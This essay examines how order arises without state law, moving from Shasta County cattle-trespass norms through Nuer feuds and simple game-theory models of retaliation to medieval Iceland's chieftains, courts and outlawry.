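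A local politician, Supervisor John Caton, had more success when he warned Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of dangerous road. Ellis delayed for months but had the fence up by the time the board met in February 1982, and the board left the range open. By then his banks had begun to repossess his herd. He left the county in May, after ordering his men to destroy the fence.

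### The close-knit group hypothesis

In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson turned his findings into a general hypothesis. It concerns groups that he calls close-knit. The people in them, as Astral Codex Ten quotes him, create and keep up norms "whose content serves to maximize the aggregate welfare" that they get from their "workaday affairs with one another". Each term limits the claim:

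- A group is *close-knit* if informal power is spread widely among its members and the information they need to use that power moves easily between them. A small population helps, but the definition sets no maximum size.
- *Aggregate welfare* is the members' total benefit, valued as an ordinary member would value it. Someone who finds stray cattle unusually upsetting gets no special allowance.
- *Workaday affairs* are everyday dealings among people who already have ground rules against murder, theft and enslavement. The hypothesis does not cover the ground rules themselves.

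The last limit matters most for order without a sovereign. The hypothesis is about the norms neighbors develop when they can already count on not being killed or robbed, and that security is much of what order means.

The cattle norm fits fairly well. A rancher can usually prevent trespass more cheaply than his neighbors can, and holding him responsible for it in every case avoids arguments about whether he was careless. Ellickson predicts that the norm was different in the mid-nineteenth century, when it was cheaper for farmers to fence cattle out because barbed wire did not exist and fields of crops were rare. California's law of 1850 did put the burden of fencing on farmers, but this is weak support because his own study found that norms can differ from the law.

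Astral Codex Ten points out that a test of whether norms maximize what people value can easily become circular, by inferring those values from the norms themselves. A proper test needs a separate measure of how much a stray cow bothers people, but Ellickson relies on informal judgments.

### Where neighborliness runs out

Ellis had little to lose from gossip. He probably never belonged to the close-knit group. If so, his case doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does mean that the group's sanctions were weakest against the man who did the most damage. Ellickson found only one other trespass victim in the area who had turned to a lawyer, and both parties to that dispute were also outsiders to local society. Residents called the four men things like "bad apples" and "odd ducks".

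The anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, doubts that ranchers and ranchette owners formed one close-knit group. Ranchette owners were mostly newcomers who lacked the ranchers' ties to one another and to county officials, so power was not widely spread. The fight over Ellis gives her some support. Heinz's petition to close the range drew 42 signatures, while two petitions against closure drew 170. But the sides did not divide neatly, since Brennan, who had lost his hay to Ellis, drafted the larger petition against closure.

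Collisions between cars and cattle involve far more money than lost grass, and they can kill people. Cattlemen insist that in open range "the motorist buys the cow". According to Astral Codex Ten, they are wrong, because the type of range makes almost no legal difference in these accidents, and ranchers who end up in court settle or lose. One underinsured couple lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle. Neighborly norms evidently don't settle such cases. The high stakes may be the reason, but so may the fact that many motorists are strangers. Ellickson reports that trespass victims were more likely to claim money after an unusually large loss, which suggests that stakes matter even among neighbors.

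Norms that work well for a group's members can harm outsiders. Ellickson's book describes how nineteenth-century whalers settled who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. Where whales were slow and seldom broke free, a crew owned a whale only while it was attached to their boat. Where whales often escaped, the first crew to land a harpoon kept its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. These rules made hunting efficient, but no norm limited the catch. On a smaller scale, law professors photocopied articles for their classes in breach of copyright. They generally did not copy large parts of books, which earn royalties for authors like themselves.

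### The law behind the fence

In *Order without Lawyers* (1993), the political scientist John Brigham objects that the study treats law as little more than the trespass rules that lawyers know. Law also defines who owns the land, where it ends and what counts as a fence, so the rarity of lawsuits doesn't show that law was irrelevant to the disputes.

Much in the study supports him. Ranchers prided themselves on solving their own problems, but they called officials when rustlers stole their cattle. Ellis ignored gossip but gave way to the threat of a new ordinance. When the board closed an area, ranchers who let their cattle roam became reluctant to graze them there because they feared liability for road accidents. The law changed their behavior even though they had misunderstood it.

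The best reply is that courts cannot explain what the norm required. If neighbors had been anticipating what a judge would decide, they would have handled strays differently in open and closed range, and Ellickson found no case in which they did. Ranchers in open range accepted a responsibility that the law did not impose, and victims in closed range gave up money that the law would have awarded them. The whalers' rules support the same reply, since according to Astral Codex Ten they came first and the courts adopted them later.

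This reply holds for the content of the norm but not for the peace in which people enforced it. Without police to deter anything worse, killing a bull could start a feud. Ellickson concedes, in a passage that Yngvesson quotes, that a close-knit group always has basic rules from outside, "legal or otherwise". The word "otherwise" allows for a source other than the state, but the state was always present in Shasta County.

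### Why norms should be efficient at all

A norm that neighbors can enforce need not be a good one. In *The Irrelevance of Law*, his review of the book for Reason, David Friedman complains that Ellickson never explains where norms come from or why they tend to be efficient. Nobody designed the rules about strays. Societies with better norms might gradually replace or absorb the others, but that would take centuries, whereas whalers seem to have changed their rules quickly when they began to hunt different species.

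Friedman suggests that norms evolve through much smaller groups. Two whaling captains can agree on a sensible rule about harpooned whales and profit from it immediately, whatever other ships do. Others copy them or join them, and the rule spreads. If he is right, a norm that benefits people only when everyone follows it will not arise, however valuable it would be. This would explain why whalers had rules for sharing a catch but none for preserving the whales.

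Ellickson's account is a conjecture, and some norms are hard to explain by efficiency. Astral Codex Ten cites a tribe that, when a man died, cut a finger off each of his close female relatives. Ellickson expects people to drop harmful rituals as they become better educated, but it is unclear what more education would have taught this tribe about the harm of losing a finger.

Norms against violence may also fail to meet Friedman's condition. Two ranchers can gain by forgiving each other's strays even if nobody else in the county does. But two households that agree to give up their weapons may end up worse off, because neither can defend itself against neighbors who kept theirs.

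## Feud and the threat of retaliation

Ranchers who quarreled over a cow could count on the police if the dispute turned deadly. Where there are no police, a man with enemies needs some other reason to think they won't kill him. He can threaten revenge, but the threat normally ends with his death. Friedman argues in *Feud Law* that feud systems preserved the threat by giving the dead man's kin a claim against the killer.

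A *feud* is rule-governed retaliation between groups, in which a killing gives the victim's side a claim to revenge or payment. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one. Groups at war recognize no common way of settling killings, which is why the Nuer had feuds within a tribe but wars between tribes. Wars also involve larger forces. William Ian Miller, a scholar of medieval Iceland quoted in First Things' *Art of the Feud*, says feuding groups muster only occasionally and for limited purposes.

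Private revenge can end after each side has committed one act of violence. In *Feud*, the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil uses the word "feud" only when there are at least three acts: an injury, revenge for it, and revenge for the revenge. Punishment needs the backing of some authority over both parties. If that authority accepts a revenge killing as just and gets the first killer's kin not to retaliate, Pospisil counts the killing as law.

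Pospisil's three-act minimum makes it hard to judge whether feud keeps the peace, because it leaves out every killing that ended in payment and every killing that someone decided not to commit. Evans-Pritchard uses "feud" for the whole relation between two sides with an unsettled death between them, whether or not anyone strikes again. So Pospisil can treat feud as the opposite of law, while Evans-Pritchard calls the fear of it the main guarantee of a Nuer's life and property.

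The rules of feuding both require revenge and limit it. Pospisil cites the Nuba of Sudan, who required that a man be killed for a man and a woman for a woman, and expected the second victim to be about as old as the first. Avengers who killed more people than the rules allowed had to give the other clan a person to adopt.

### Why relatives have to answer

Under *collective liability*, any member of a group may have to answer for what another member did. Nuer avengers looked for the killer first, but they had a right to kill any of his close relatives in the male line. They had no right to kill his cousins through his mother or his father's sister, because those cousins belonged to other lineages.

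Exposing a killer's brothers to retaliation helps to deter killing in two ways. A killer can't end the danger of retaliation by running away, because he leaves brothers behind. His brothers also have reason to restrain him before he kills anyone. They are better placed to do this than a stranger, since they see him every day and he will need their help if he gets into a fight. They also stand to lose property, because the compensation for killing a Nuer was in theory forty to fifty cattle, and brothers owned their herd jointly.

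Some Nuer customs suggest that people worried about where a fight could lead. Men from the same village fought with clubs, because a spear might kill someone and split the community, and bystanders usually pulled them apart. If a man speared someone from a nearby village, his own village would send the victim's people the spear, so that they could treat it with magic, and a sheep for sacrifice. According to Evans-Pritchard, kinsmen supported a man only if he was in the right. But he also reports that elders encouraged children to settle all disputes by fighting, and that a Nuer who felt wronged would issue a challenge without asking anybody's advice. Relatives may have had more influence over what happened after a fight began than over whether it began.

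Collective liability can also push relatives to the killer's side. If the avengers will treat a cousin as an enemy whatever he does, he may be safest fighting alongside the killer. Collective liability can restrain people only if relatives have a way to avoid revenge, such as paying compensation for the death or disowning the killer.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied Montenegrin feuds in the field and in archives in the 1960s. Otterbein's *Feuding* explains that Boehm's book *Blood Revenge* uses them to develop hypotheses about any society that feuds. Montenegrins belonged to households, clans and tribes, traced descent through men, and lived near their male kin. In Boehm's account, feud was a fairly deliberate way of managing conflict. Arbitrators could offset the deaths and wounds on each side and set a payment for the difference, and a clan could cast out a man whose violence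 was doing it too much harm. However, Boehm was reconstructing a system that had ended about a century earlier, and archives and memories preserve killings much better than they preserve cases where relatives prevented one.

### Forty cattle and a man in a leopard skin

Smaller Nuer groups belonged to larger ones. The Leng and Nyarkwac sections of the Lou tribe had a long feud, but they would unite if either fought the larger Rumjok section. Rumjok would in turn join both of them against the Mor, who made up the other half of the tribe, and in theory the whole tribe would unite against outsiders. Anthropologists call this a *segmentary* system. It partly substituted for a sovereign, because a group under attack could often find allies about as strong as its enemy's. Other sections usually stayed out if the two sides were evenly matched and joined in if one was too weak to fight alone.

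The balance did not always hold. Sometime in the late nineteenth century the Yol section of the Gaajok tribe, with help from a neighboring tribe, beat the Wangkac section so badly that the Wangkac left their homes. When they came back they were too exhausted to resume the feud.

A killing within a tribe could end in payment, through the leopard-skin chief. Evans-Pritchard describes the procedure:

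1. The killer hurries to the chief's home, where nobody may shed blood. The chief cuts his arm to let out the dead man's blood, and he may not eat or drink until this is done.
2. The victim's kin keep watch in case he leaves. They take any chance to spear him, but do not look for one very persistently.
3. After some weeks, when tempers have cooled and the mortuary ceremony is over, the chief finds out what cattle the killer's family has and asks the victim's kin to accept them.
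4. They refuse, as honor requires. More distant relatives, who will get none of the cattle and can afford to be less proud, urge them to accept.
5. The chief threatens a curse and raises his spear over an ox. One of the family catches his arm and says that they will take the cattle. They declare that they are doing it only to honor him.
6. The killer's kin hand over about twenty animals, the two sides hold ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's family can move about again. The rest of the debt may take years to pay.

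Some of the cattle go toward marrying a wife in the dead man's name, so that he can have heirs.

The chief seldom belongs to the tribe's dominant clan, which makes him easier for both sides to trust. He can't compel anyone to settle, but he offers the victim's family a way to do so without looking afraid. Everyone knows in advance how far he will go and when the family will give in. Evans-Pritchard concludes that the procedure works only if both sides want peace. His account relies mostly on what Nuer told him, since he attended only one such discussion, in unusual circumstances.

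Among the Nuer, distance made feuds much harder to settle. Someone who killed a cousin paid perhaps twenty cattle, and the feud ended quickly. Neighboring villages also settled soon because they had to go on mixing. Between larger sections, unsettled deaths piled up. After a big fight, the dead men's families often got neither revenge nor cattle and waited for the next fight. The arrangement therefore protected a Nuer well from his neighbors' grudges but very little from people a few days' walk away.

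### Relatives on both sides

The anthropologist Max Gluckman used the Nuer to argue that quarrels can hold a society together. Some loyalties lead people to fight, but others tie them to the enemy and hold them back. Elizabeth Colson found a similar pattern among the Plateau Tonga, in what is now Zambia. The Tonga traced descent through women, and members of a clan lived in many villages, married to people from other clans. A killing could therefore put spouses or neighbors on opposite sides, giving them good reason to want a settlement. Pospisil reports that Gluckman even claimed that feud unites the larger group because it forces people to have go-betweens.

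The Nuer material partly supports this thesis. Nuer said that a feud was unlikely to develop between groups that had often intermarried. Some of the relatives who urged the victim's family to take the cattle were related to him through women. Evans-Pritchard compares ties of kinship, marriage and shared interest to elastic, which stretches during a feud and then pulls the communities back together.

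Yet he also found more hostility between neighboring villages and small sections than between large sections or whole tribes. In one part of western Nuerland, villages within five miles of one another feuded constantly. He concluded that the more contact people had, the more intense the opposition between them, though he admitted that this sounded paradoxical. If ties across groups prevented violence, the villages with the most ties should have been the most peaceful.

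Neighbors also have more to fight about, such as grazing, water and each other's wives, and they live close enough to attack each other. Ties and occasions for quarrels increase together, so Evans-Pritchard's observation can't show that the ties themselves did any harm. The safer reading is that they shortened feuds but did little to prevent them. Even then, a person's stake in peace helps settle a feud only if others will listen to that person. A wife whose brother had killed one of her husband's kinsmen had as much reason as anyone to want a settlement, but Nuer women generally played no leading part in public affairs.

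### One mistake between two players

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation can go wrong even when neither player wants a fight. The usual payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and, if only one cheats, 5 for the cheat and 0 for the victim. Under a strategy called *tit for tat*, each player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. This deters cheating if players are patient, and two people who follow it can cooperate indefinitely. Now suppose player A cheats once by accident.

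| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheats by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Retaliates | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |

The players take turns retaliating forever, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both of them cheating in every round. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the players will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of cooperating and cheating, and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

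One remedy is to forgive some offenses at random. If a victim lets an offense pass with probability *g*, a single mistake leads on average to (1 − *g*)/*g* acts of retaliation before someone forgives. Forgiving a third of the time brings the average down to two. More forgiveness would end quarrels sooner but also make cheating worthwhile. A player who cheats once and then cooperates again gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the victim retaliates. Even a perfectly patient player is deterred only if 3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, so *g* can't be more than one third.

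Compensation avoids this trade-off. Suppose A pays B 3 after the mistake and both go back to cooperating. B ends the first round with 3, the same as if A had cooperated. A ends it with 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than he would have got by cooperating, so he has no reason to defect on purpose and call it a mistake. Together they lose 1 point once, instead of 1 point in every round of the cycle of revenge. But both have to agree on who owes whom, and B has to believe that A will pay.

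A patient victim does better to settle than to start the cycle of retaliation, and a would-be killer can anticipate this. If every family took the cattle right away, a rich man could treat killing as an expense. The Nuer family's show of refusal may be partly meant to prevent this. It keeps revenge a real possibility until the last moment, and the killer has to spend those weeks in hiding.

### Spirals and policing

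Another difficulty for groups is that people often can't tell members of another group apart. James Fearon and David Laitin's *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) shows that either of two sets of expectations can keep peace between two groups.

In a *spiral equilibrium*, people respond to an offense by treating every member of the offender's group as an enemy. His group does the same, so a dispute between two people quickly spreads. Everyone fears this result, so nobody commits the first offense. With *in-group policing*, the victim's group ignores the offense because it correctly expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

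The earlier payoffs show roughly when each penalty deters cheating. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a person's dealings are with the other group, that his discount factor δ is 0.9, and that either penalty, once it begins, permanently cuts his payoff in the affected dealings from 3 to 1. Cheating an outsider gains him 2. A spiral reduces his later payoffs by 2*p* × 0.9/0.1, or 18*p*, so it deters him only if at least one in nine of his dealings is with outsiders. Policing reduces them by 18(1 − *p*), so it deters him only if at least one in nine is with his own people. Fear of a spiral therefore suits groups that deal with each other regularly, while policing can protect outsiders whom people rarely meet.

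Policing requires more in other respects than a spiral of retaliation, which needs only anger and a way to recognize the other side. The offender's group has to find out what he did, which may depend on believing an outsider's word against his, and it has to be willing to punish him. The victim's group has to hold back, and it may never see the punishment.

Policing handles mistakes much better than fear of a spiral of retaliation does. If two groups have a hundred dealings with each other a month, and one in a thousand goes wrong by accident, the chance of at least one accident within a year is about 70 percent. Under policing, one person loses his standing as a result, whereas groups that rely on fear of a spiral may lose the peace altogether.

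Real feuds combine spirals of retaliation with groups policing their own members. Allowing revenge against an offender's brother creates a small spiral, and fear of it gives the brother a reason to police the offender. The Nuer kept the spiral small by limiting who could be killed, and they could end it by paying cattle as compensation. Between large sections, where people had few dealings and feuds were rarely settled, people had little to lose and little reason to punish their own members.

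### Hitting back at the punisher

In the usual public goods experiment, players can spend tokens to punish free riders, who cannot retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let them retaliate. People who had been contributing became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups that had no means of punishment.

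An earlier working paper, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gives details of sessions in which players changed groups every round. They played ten rounds in groups of four, and each player received 20 units per round. After contributing and punishing, players learned who had punished them and could pay to reduce that person's earnings. They retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of the retaliations were exactly as severe as the original punishment, and 13 percent were more severe. By the last round, players were contributing about 3 of their 20 units, compared with about 9 in a single session where nobody could retaliate and about 2 where nobody could punish.

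The experiment isolates one weakness of private punishment well, but it leaves out most of what makes a feud. Nikiforakis changed the players' identifying numbers every round, so nobody could become known as a fair punisher or a vengeful one. Players also couldn't defend a punisher who had suffered retaliation, or offer compensation. Andrighetto and colleagues, in *Frontiers in Behavioral Neuroscience*, ran a similar game in which players kept the same identifiers. Comparing their results with earlier experiments, they did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Communication mattered more, and groups that could communicate contributed and earned more whether or not players could retaliate. Nuer villagers knew each other and could talk, which should have made private punishment safer for them than for strangers at computers. However, a man deciding whether to confront a killer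 risked far more than Nikiforakis's players, for whom a unit was worth four pence.

### How feuds get out of hand

Nuer told Evans-Pritchard how a quarrel over songs had split the Leek, a tribe in the west. Prominent men of two sections had insulted each other in verse. Their young men fought, and one on each side died. Although the losses were equal, the fighting went on until one side, the Deng and Cuaagh sections, moved across the river. The next year they came back for the dry season, and on their way home they drove off cattle belonging to their enemies, the Keunyang. When six of the Deng and Cuaagh girls went back to a camp hut for some dairy vessels, Keunyang men ambushed and killed them, though Nuer were not supposed to kill their own women even in war.

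It is hard to agree on when a feud is even because people disagree about which offense came first. Evans-Pritchard found that Nuer rarely denied what they had done, but claimed that it was a response to something the other side had done earlier. A man who took a cow by stealth from a fellow tribesman always considered that he was collecting a debt. If each side thinks the other struck first, each sees its own last blow as settling the matter and the next blow it receives as a new offense. They can then keep retaliating like the two players in the table, even though neither has made a mistake given what it believes.

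Retaliation also protects people only in proportion to their strength. Nuer could list the compensation for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg, but they said a man would get it if his kinsmen were strong enough to retaliate. Evans-Pritchard never recorded anyone receiving it except from a government court. A member of a weak lineage could be in the right and get nothing, and a strong lineage had less to fear from wronging him.

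Honor makes the threat of revenge believable, but it can also prevent a settlement from lasting. The Nuer said that "a feud never ends". Payment in cattle secured a truce, but at the settlement ceremonies the dead man's kin assured his ghost that they would one day avenge him properly. When they married a wife in his name, sometimes using part of those cattle, they prayed that she would bear a son to do it. For years afterward the two families avoided each other at dances, where someone might bump into an old enemy and start a fight.

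Much of the burden of a feud fell on people who had done nothing. The Nuer accepted this up to a point. When the colonial government took hostages to make one community hand over two prophets, the Nuer's main complaint to Evans-Pritchard was that the hostages came from the wrong lineages. But their own feuds also spread beyond lineages. People at feud could not eat in the same homesteads, and since a man ate in every homestead in his village, the ban soon covered all his neighbors. The men of a village went to dances in battle formation, and if an enemy attacked one of them, the rest had to fight for him, even if the feud did not directly concern them.

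## Customary law without a state

When Nuer disagreed about who had struck first, nobody could settle the question, because even the leopard-skin chief gave no judgment. *Customary law* means publicly known, non-state rules and procedures for settling disputes. People can find out the rules before they act, and complaints must go through a set procedure that ends in a verdict. Outsiders accept the verdict as settling who was in the wrong, even if they would have decided differently.

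In medieval Iceland, if a court outlawed the loser of a case, the winner could kill him, and the dead man's kin had no legal claim against the killer. People enforce ordinary norms without such a verdict. A Shasta County rancher whose neighbor's bull keeps breaking in must decide for himself when he has put up with enough, and he risks others thinking he overreacted.

A verdict does not enforce itself, however. Somebody still has to act on it, and it isn't obvious why anyone but the victim would.

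### How a verdict gathers punishers

*Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast 2013) reinterprets several historical cases, including medieval Iceland, using a model the two had developed earlier. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast is a political scientist who also worked on the model of the Champagne fairs. The Champagne model assumed that everyone agreed on what counted as cheating, and the newer model drops this assumption. For example, a workshop owner with no spare stock may consider a late delivery a serious wrong, while a buyer with a full warehouse hardly notices it.

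The model has one seller and two buyers, who deal with him repeatedly and pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can save money at one buyer's expense. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other or can predict what the other would call a wrong. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one round.

A victim may need others' help to deter cheating. Suppose a seller has two buyers, each of whom pays 6 for goods worth 10 to him. Delivering the goods honestly costs the seller 3 per buyer, and everyone values the next round at 0.9 of this one. The seller saves 3 by cheating one buyer. If only the victim boycotts him, he loses a profit of 3 in the next round, worth 2.7 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott him, he loses 5.4 and would have done better to be honest. But the second buyer has lost nothing, and joining the boycott means giving up a good deal for someone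 he doesn't care about.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. It might be a court, a council of elders or a body of religious teaching, and it needs no power to punish. Each buyer joins the boycott to show that he still finds the rules worth upholding. If he keeps buying, the seller and the other buyer conclude that he has given up on the rules. Nobody then expects an effective boycott again, so he loses his own protection.

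A buyer will join a boycott only if the rules agree often enough with his own idea of a wrong. Suppose that an undeterred seller would cheat him in one round out of five. He would still buy, since he would get goods worth 8 on average for 6, so a boycott costs him a profit of 2. If the rules condemn a fraction *r* of the acts he considers wrongful, deterrence saves him 0.2 × 10 × *r*, or 2*r*, in every later round. If he values each round at 0.9 of the one before, those savings are worth 2*r* × 0.9/0.1 = 18*r* today, so he joins if *r* is at least one in nine. If he valued each round at only half of the one before, the savings would be worth just 2*r*, and the rules would have to match his view completely. He also needs a closer match if he doubts that the other buyer will join.

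So people can help to enforce rules that they often disagree with, as long as they are patient. But the rules need certain features:

- **Generality and stability.** People must be able to work out how the rules apply to a situation that has not come up before. The rules must also stay much the same, apply to future conduct and mean in practice what they say. Otherwise a buyer can't tell whether they will protect him later.
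- **Clarity, with one final interpreter.** If two buyers read a rule differently, one may stay out of a boycott in good faith and the other may think he has deserted.
- **Neutral reasoning.** The answer should not depend on who applies the rule. A buyer who proposed his own private standard would win little support.
- **Public reasoning and an open hearing.** A victim needs a chance to explain circumstances that nobody else could have known about.
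- **Universality, in a limited sense.** The rules must address the interests of everyone whose help is needed to punish.

The mathematics proves that scattered people could enforce such rules, but it doesn't explain how the rules would arise. The arguments for neutral reasoning and open hearings are conjectures outside the proof. In the model, the seller can't fight back, which makes punishing him much safer than punishing a killer. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if members of an elite can deter wrongdoers by themselves, nothing in the model stops the rules from ignoring wrongs done to peasants.

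### Iceland's chieftains and courts

Settlers, many from Norway, began arriving in Iceland around 870 and founded a national assembly, the Althing, around 930. In *Discovering Law*, the economists Kerekes and Williamson give a favorable account of the legal system that developed around it.

Its leading figures were chieftains, called *goðar* (singular *goði*). A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, share, give away or leave to an heir. It came with a seat on the law council and usually the right to appoint judges, but no territory. Every farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, but he could normally choose any in his quarter of the island who would have him, so neighbors could follow rival chieftains. Gogłoza explains that either party could end the tie at a set time of year by a declaration before witnesses. Since a chieftain needed his followers' support to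 get anything done in court, one who let them down could lose his influence and might even have to sell his position.

The Althing met for two weeks each June. A chieftain could require one in nine of his tax-paying farmers to come with him, and those who stayed home paid a tax to compensate the travelers. The law council, in which only chieftains voted, amended old laws and made new ones. It also elected the *lawspeaker*, the only significant national official, for a three-year term. He recited a third of the laws each year from the Law Rock but had no executive power. Chieftains reported new laws at local assemblies in the fall, where people also noted which farmers had changed sides during the summer's disputes.

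In medieval Iceland, farmers served as judges. At a local spring assembly, three chieftains each appointed twelve judges. Four Quarter Courts at the Althing heard cases that the local court could not decide and disputes between people from different local assemblies. Each Quarter Court had 36 judges, assigned by lot, and 31 of them had to agree, so six dissenters could block a judgment. Around 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court for deadlocked cases. The parties removed twelve of its 48 judges, and a simple majority of the rest decided the case.

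Courts could order an offender to pay his victim, but for serious offenses the penalty was *outlawry*, the loss of legal protection. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years, and if he stayed, he became a full outlaw. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty, and nobody was allowed to shelter him or help him leave the country. Both kinds of outlaw lost their property.

Outlawry resembles the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model because everyone learned at once whom to stop helping. It also required no prison or police. But catching an armed outlaw took far more effort from a few people than a boycott takes from each of its many participants. In Iceland, whoever had won the case had to catch the outlaw.

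### One killing, from announcement to outlawry

*Hrafnkel's Saga* follows a case through this system. Hrafnkel, a chieftain in the east of the island, has sworn to kill anyone who rides his favorite stallion without permission. Einar, a poor farmer's son who works as his shepherd, rides the horse to look for lost sheep, and Hrafnkel kills him with an axe.

He then goes home and says what he has done. Under Icelandic law, a man who promptly admitted a killing could defend it in court or settle it, but one who concealed it was a murderer, which was much more shameful.

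Einar's father, Thorbjorn, asks for compensation. Hrafnkel replies that he never pays for the men he kills, but because he regrets this killing, he offers to supply Thorbjorn with milk and meat for the rest of his life. The offer is generous, but Thorbjorn wants arbitrators to decide what he is owed. Hrafnkel refuses because arbitration would treat them as equals.

Thorbjorn hands the case over to his nephew Sam, who knows the law. Sam takes it to the Althing, where every chieftain he asks for help refuses. Then he meets two brothers from the far side of the country, one of them a chieftain, who lend him their men. When the court hears the case, their supporters pack the area so tightly that Hrafnkel can't get near enough to defend himself, and the judges outlaw him.

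Hrafnkel rides home and carries on as if nothing had happened. The verdict has no effect until Sam and the brothers arrive at dawn with an armed band, capture him and hold the court that confiscates an outlaw's property. Sam is now free to kill him, but lets him live in return for his farm and his chieftaincy. Hrafnkel moves to a nearby district and builds up a new following. Years later he kills Sam's brother, catches Sam in bed and takes the farm back. Sam asks the two brothers for help again, but they refuse because Sam had ignored their advice to kill Hrafnkel while he could.

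Hrafnkel's Saga was written in the late thirteenth century about events set in the tenth, and its author may have made up most of the story. It is therefore better evidence of what Icelanders thought could happen than of what actually happened. In the story, Hrafnkel is found to be in the wrong under the law, but he suffers for it only while someone with enough men supports the case against him.

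### Selling a claim to someone stronger

Thorbjorn's transfer of the case illustrates the central mechanism in David Friedman's 1979 article *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*. Friedman argues that transferable claims could protect weak people even when victims had to enforce the law themselves. An Icelandic victim owned his claim to compensation and could give it away or sell it. The new owner could profit from the payment and from the reputation that came with winning.

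Suppose a claim is worth 100 if collected. A poor farmer has one chance in ten of collecting it, at a cost of 15, so he is better off dropping the matter. A chieftain has eight chances in ten, at a cost of 20, so the claim is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to him. If the farmer sells him the claim for any price between zero and 60, both are better off. Anyone who robs the farmer can then expect to lose 80, just as if he had robbed the chieftain.

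Even a farmer who gets almost nothing for his claim has this protection, because the offender pays the same amount whoever collects it. Kerekes and Williamson agree with Friedman that the arrangement discouraged powerful people from abusing the poor and weak.

Transferring a claim works only if somebody strong is willing to take on the offender. A robber who is the strongest man in the district, or a friend of everyone who might buy the claim, has less to fear. Thorbjorn found a relative to take his case against Hrafnkel without payment, but nearly all the chieftains at the Althing preferred not to oppose Hrafnkel.

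Chieftains could also charge a high price for their help. In *Eyrbyggja Saga*, a farmer named Thorolf wants compensation for six of his slaves. The chieftain Arnkel, Thorolf's son, had hanged them for trying to burn a neighbor in his house. Thorolf asks Snorri, a rival chieftain, to bring the case, but Snorri is reluctant until Thorolf gives him valuable woodland. The case ends in a settlement of twelve ounces of silver for each slave. The historian Jesse Byock sees dealings like this as one of the main ways chieftains acquired farmers' land.

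Snorri also gained a legal claim he could use against a rival. Friedman treats a claim as an asset that goes to whoever can collect it most cheaply. But a chieftain may value it more for the harm it will do to an enemy, or refuse it because the offender is an ally. A poor man's chance of justice therefore depends partly on quarrels that don't involve him.

### Who could use the law

Kerekes and Williamson argue that competition for followers restrained chieftains and helped them discover rules that people wanted. They borrow the idea of discovery from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that judges discover law in a community's expectations much as markets discover prices. But Icelandic chieftains competed as advocates and protectors, not as suppliers of rival laws. A single council legislated for the whole island, so a farmer who changed chieftain stayed under the same rules. In this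 respect Iceland fits Hadfield and Weingast's model better than Hayek's, because the institution in their model states the rules deliberately and has final authority over them.

Gogłoza's main objection is that few people had the freedom to choose. An early twelfth-century chronicle put the number of farmers with full rights at 4,560, out of a population now estimated at around 60,000. Most Icelanders were laborers or dependants in someone else's household. They followed the householder's chieftain and could change households only during four days in late May. An able-bodied person with no household risked full outlawry. People could legally drive vagrants out of a neighborhood with great brutality, and even castrate or kill them.

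Slaves had even less protection. Captives and their descendants were slaves until about the middle of the eleventh century, and debt slavery lasted as long as the Commonwealth. A debt slave could own property and had some right to compensation for injuries, but had no political rights. Thorolf's claim for his six hanged slaves was for his own loss.

The ratio of about one fully qualified farmer for every thirteen people makes the system look more exclusive than it was, because the 4,560 farmers were all heads of household while the 60,000 people included children. A servant may also have benefited from his master's ability to bring a lawsuit, much as Friedman's poor farmer benefits from the chieftain who buys his claim. But a servant wronged by his own master had no chieftain of his own.

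Even farmers with full rights were not equally free. A tenant who rented his land, and perhaps his animals, from a chieftain could hardly desert him. According to the archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson, whom Gogłoza quotes, twelfth-century tenants were "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson disagrees. He considers tenants relatively independent and estimates that they made up no more than a quarter of farmers, even in the thirteenth century.

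Chieftains tried to dictate the prices of imported goods, but Byock finds that foreign merchants usually had the upper hand because they could sail on to another harbor. Historians have identified 23 landing places from before about 1180. Unlike a tenant, a merchant could leave and take his whole livelihood with him.

This is close to what the limited universality in Hadfield and Weingast's model would predict. Chieftains needed well-off farmers to sit as judges and ride with them to court. Servants, whom they needed far less, received much less from the law.

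Power mattered even after a case had begun. Most disputes ended in mediation or arbitration rather than a verdict, and the outcome was often gentler than outlawry. But when arbitrators can't enforce a settlement, it lasts only if the stronger side is willing to honor it. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), William Ian Miller treats lawsuits, arbitration and revenge as alternative moves in the same quarrel, and people chose among them partly by considering how much support each side could muster. Byock emphasizes the settlements more. In a passage that Kerekes and Williamson quote, he calls the many compromises in the sagas "literary evidence of a national process of limiting violence". The two views are compatible, since a settlement can favor the stronger party and still save lives.

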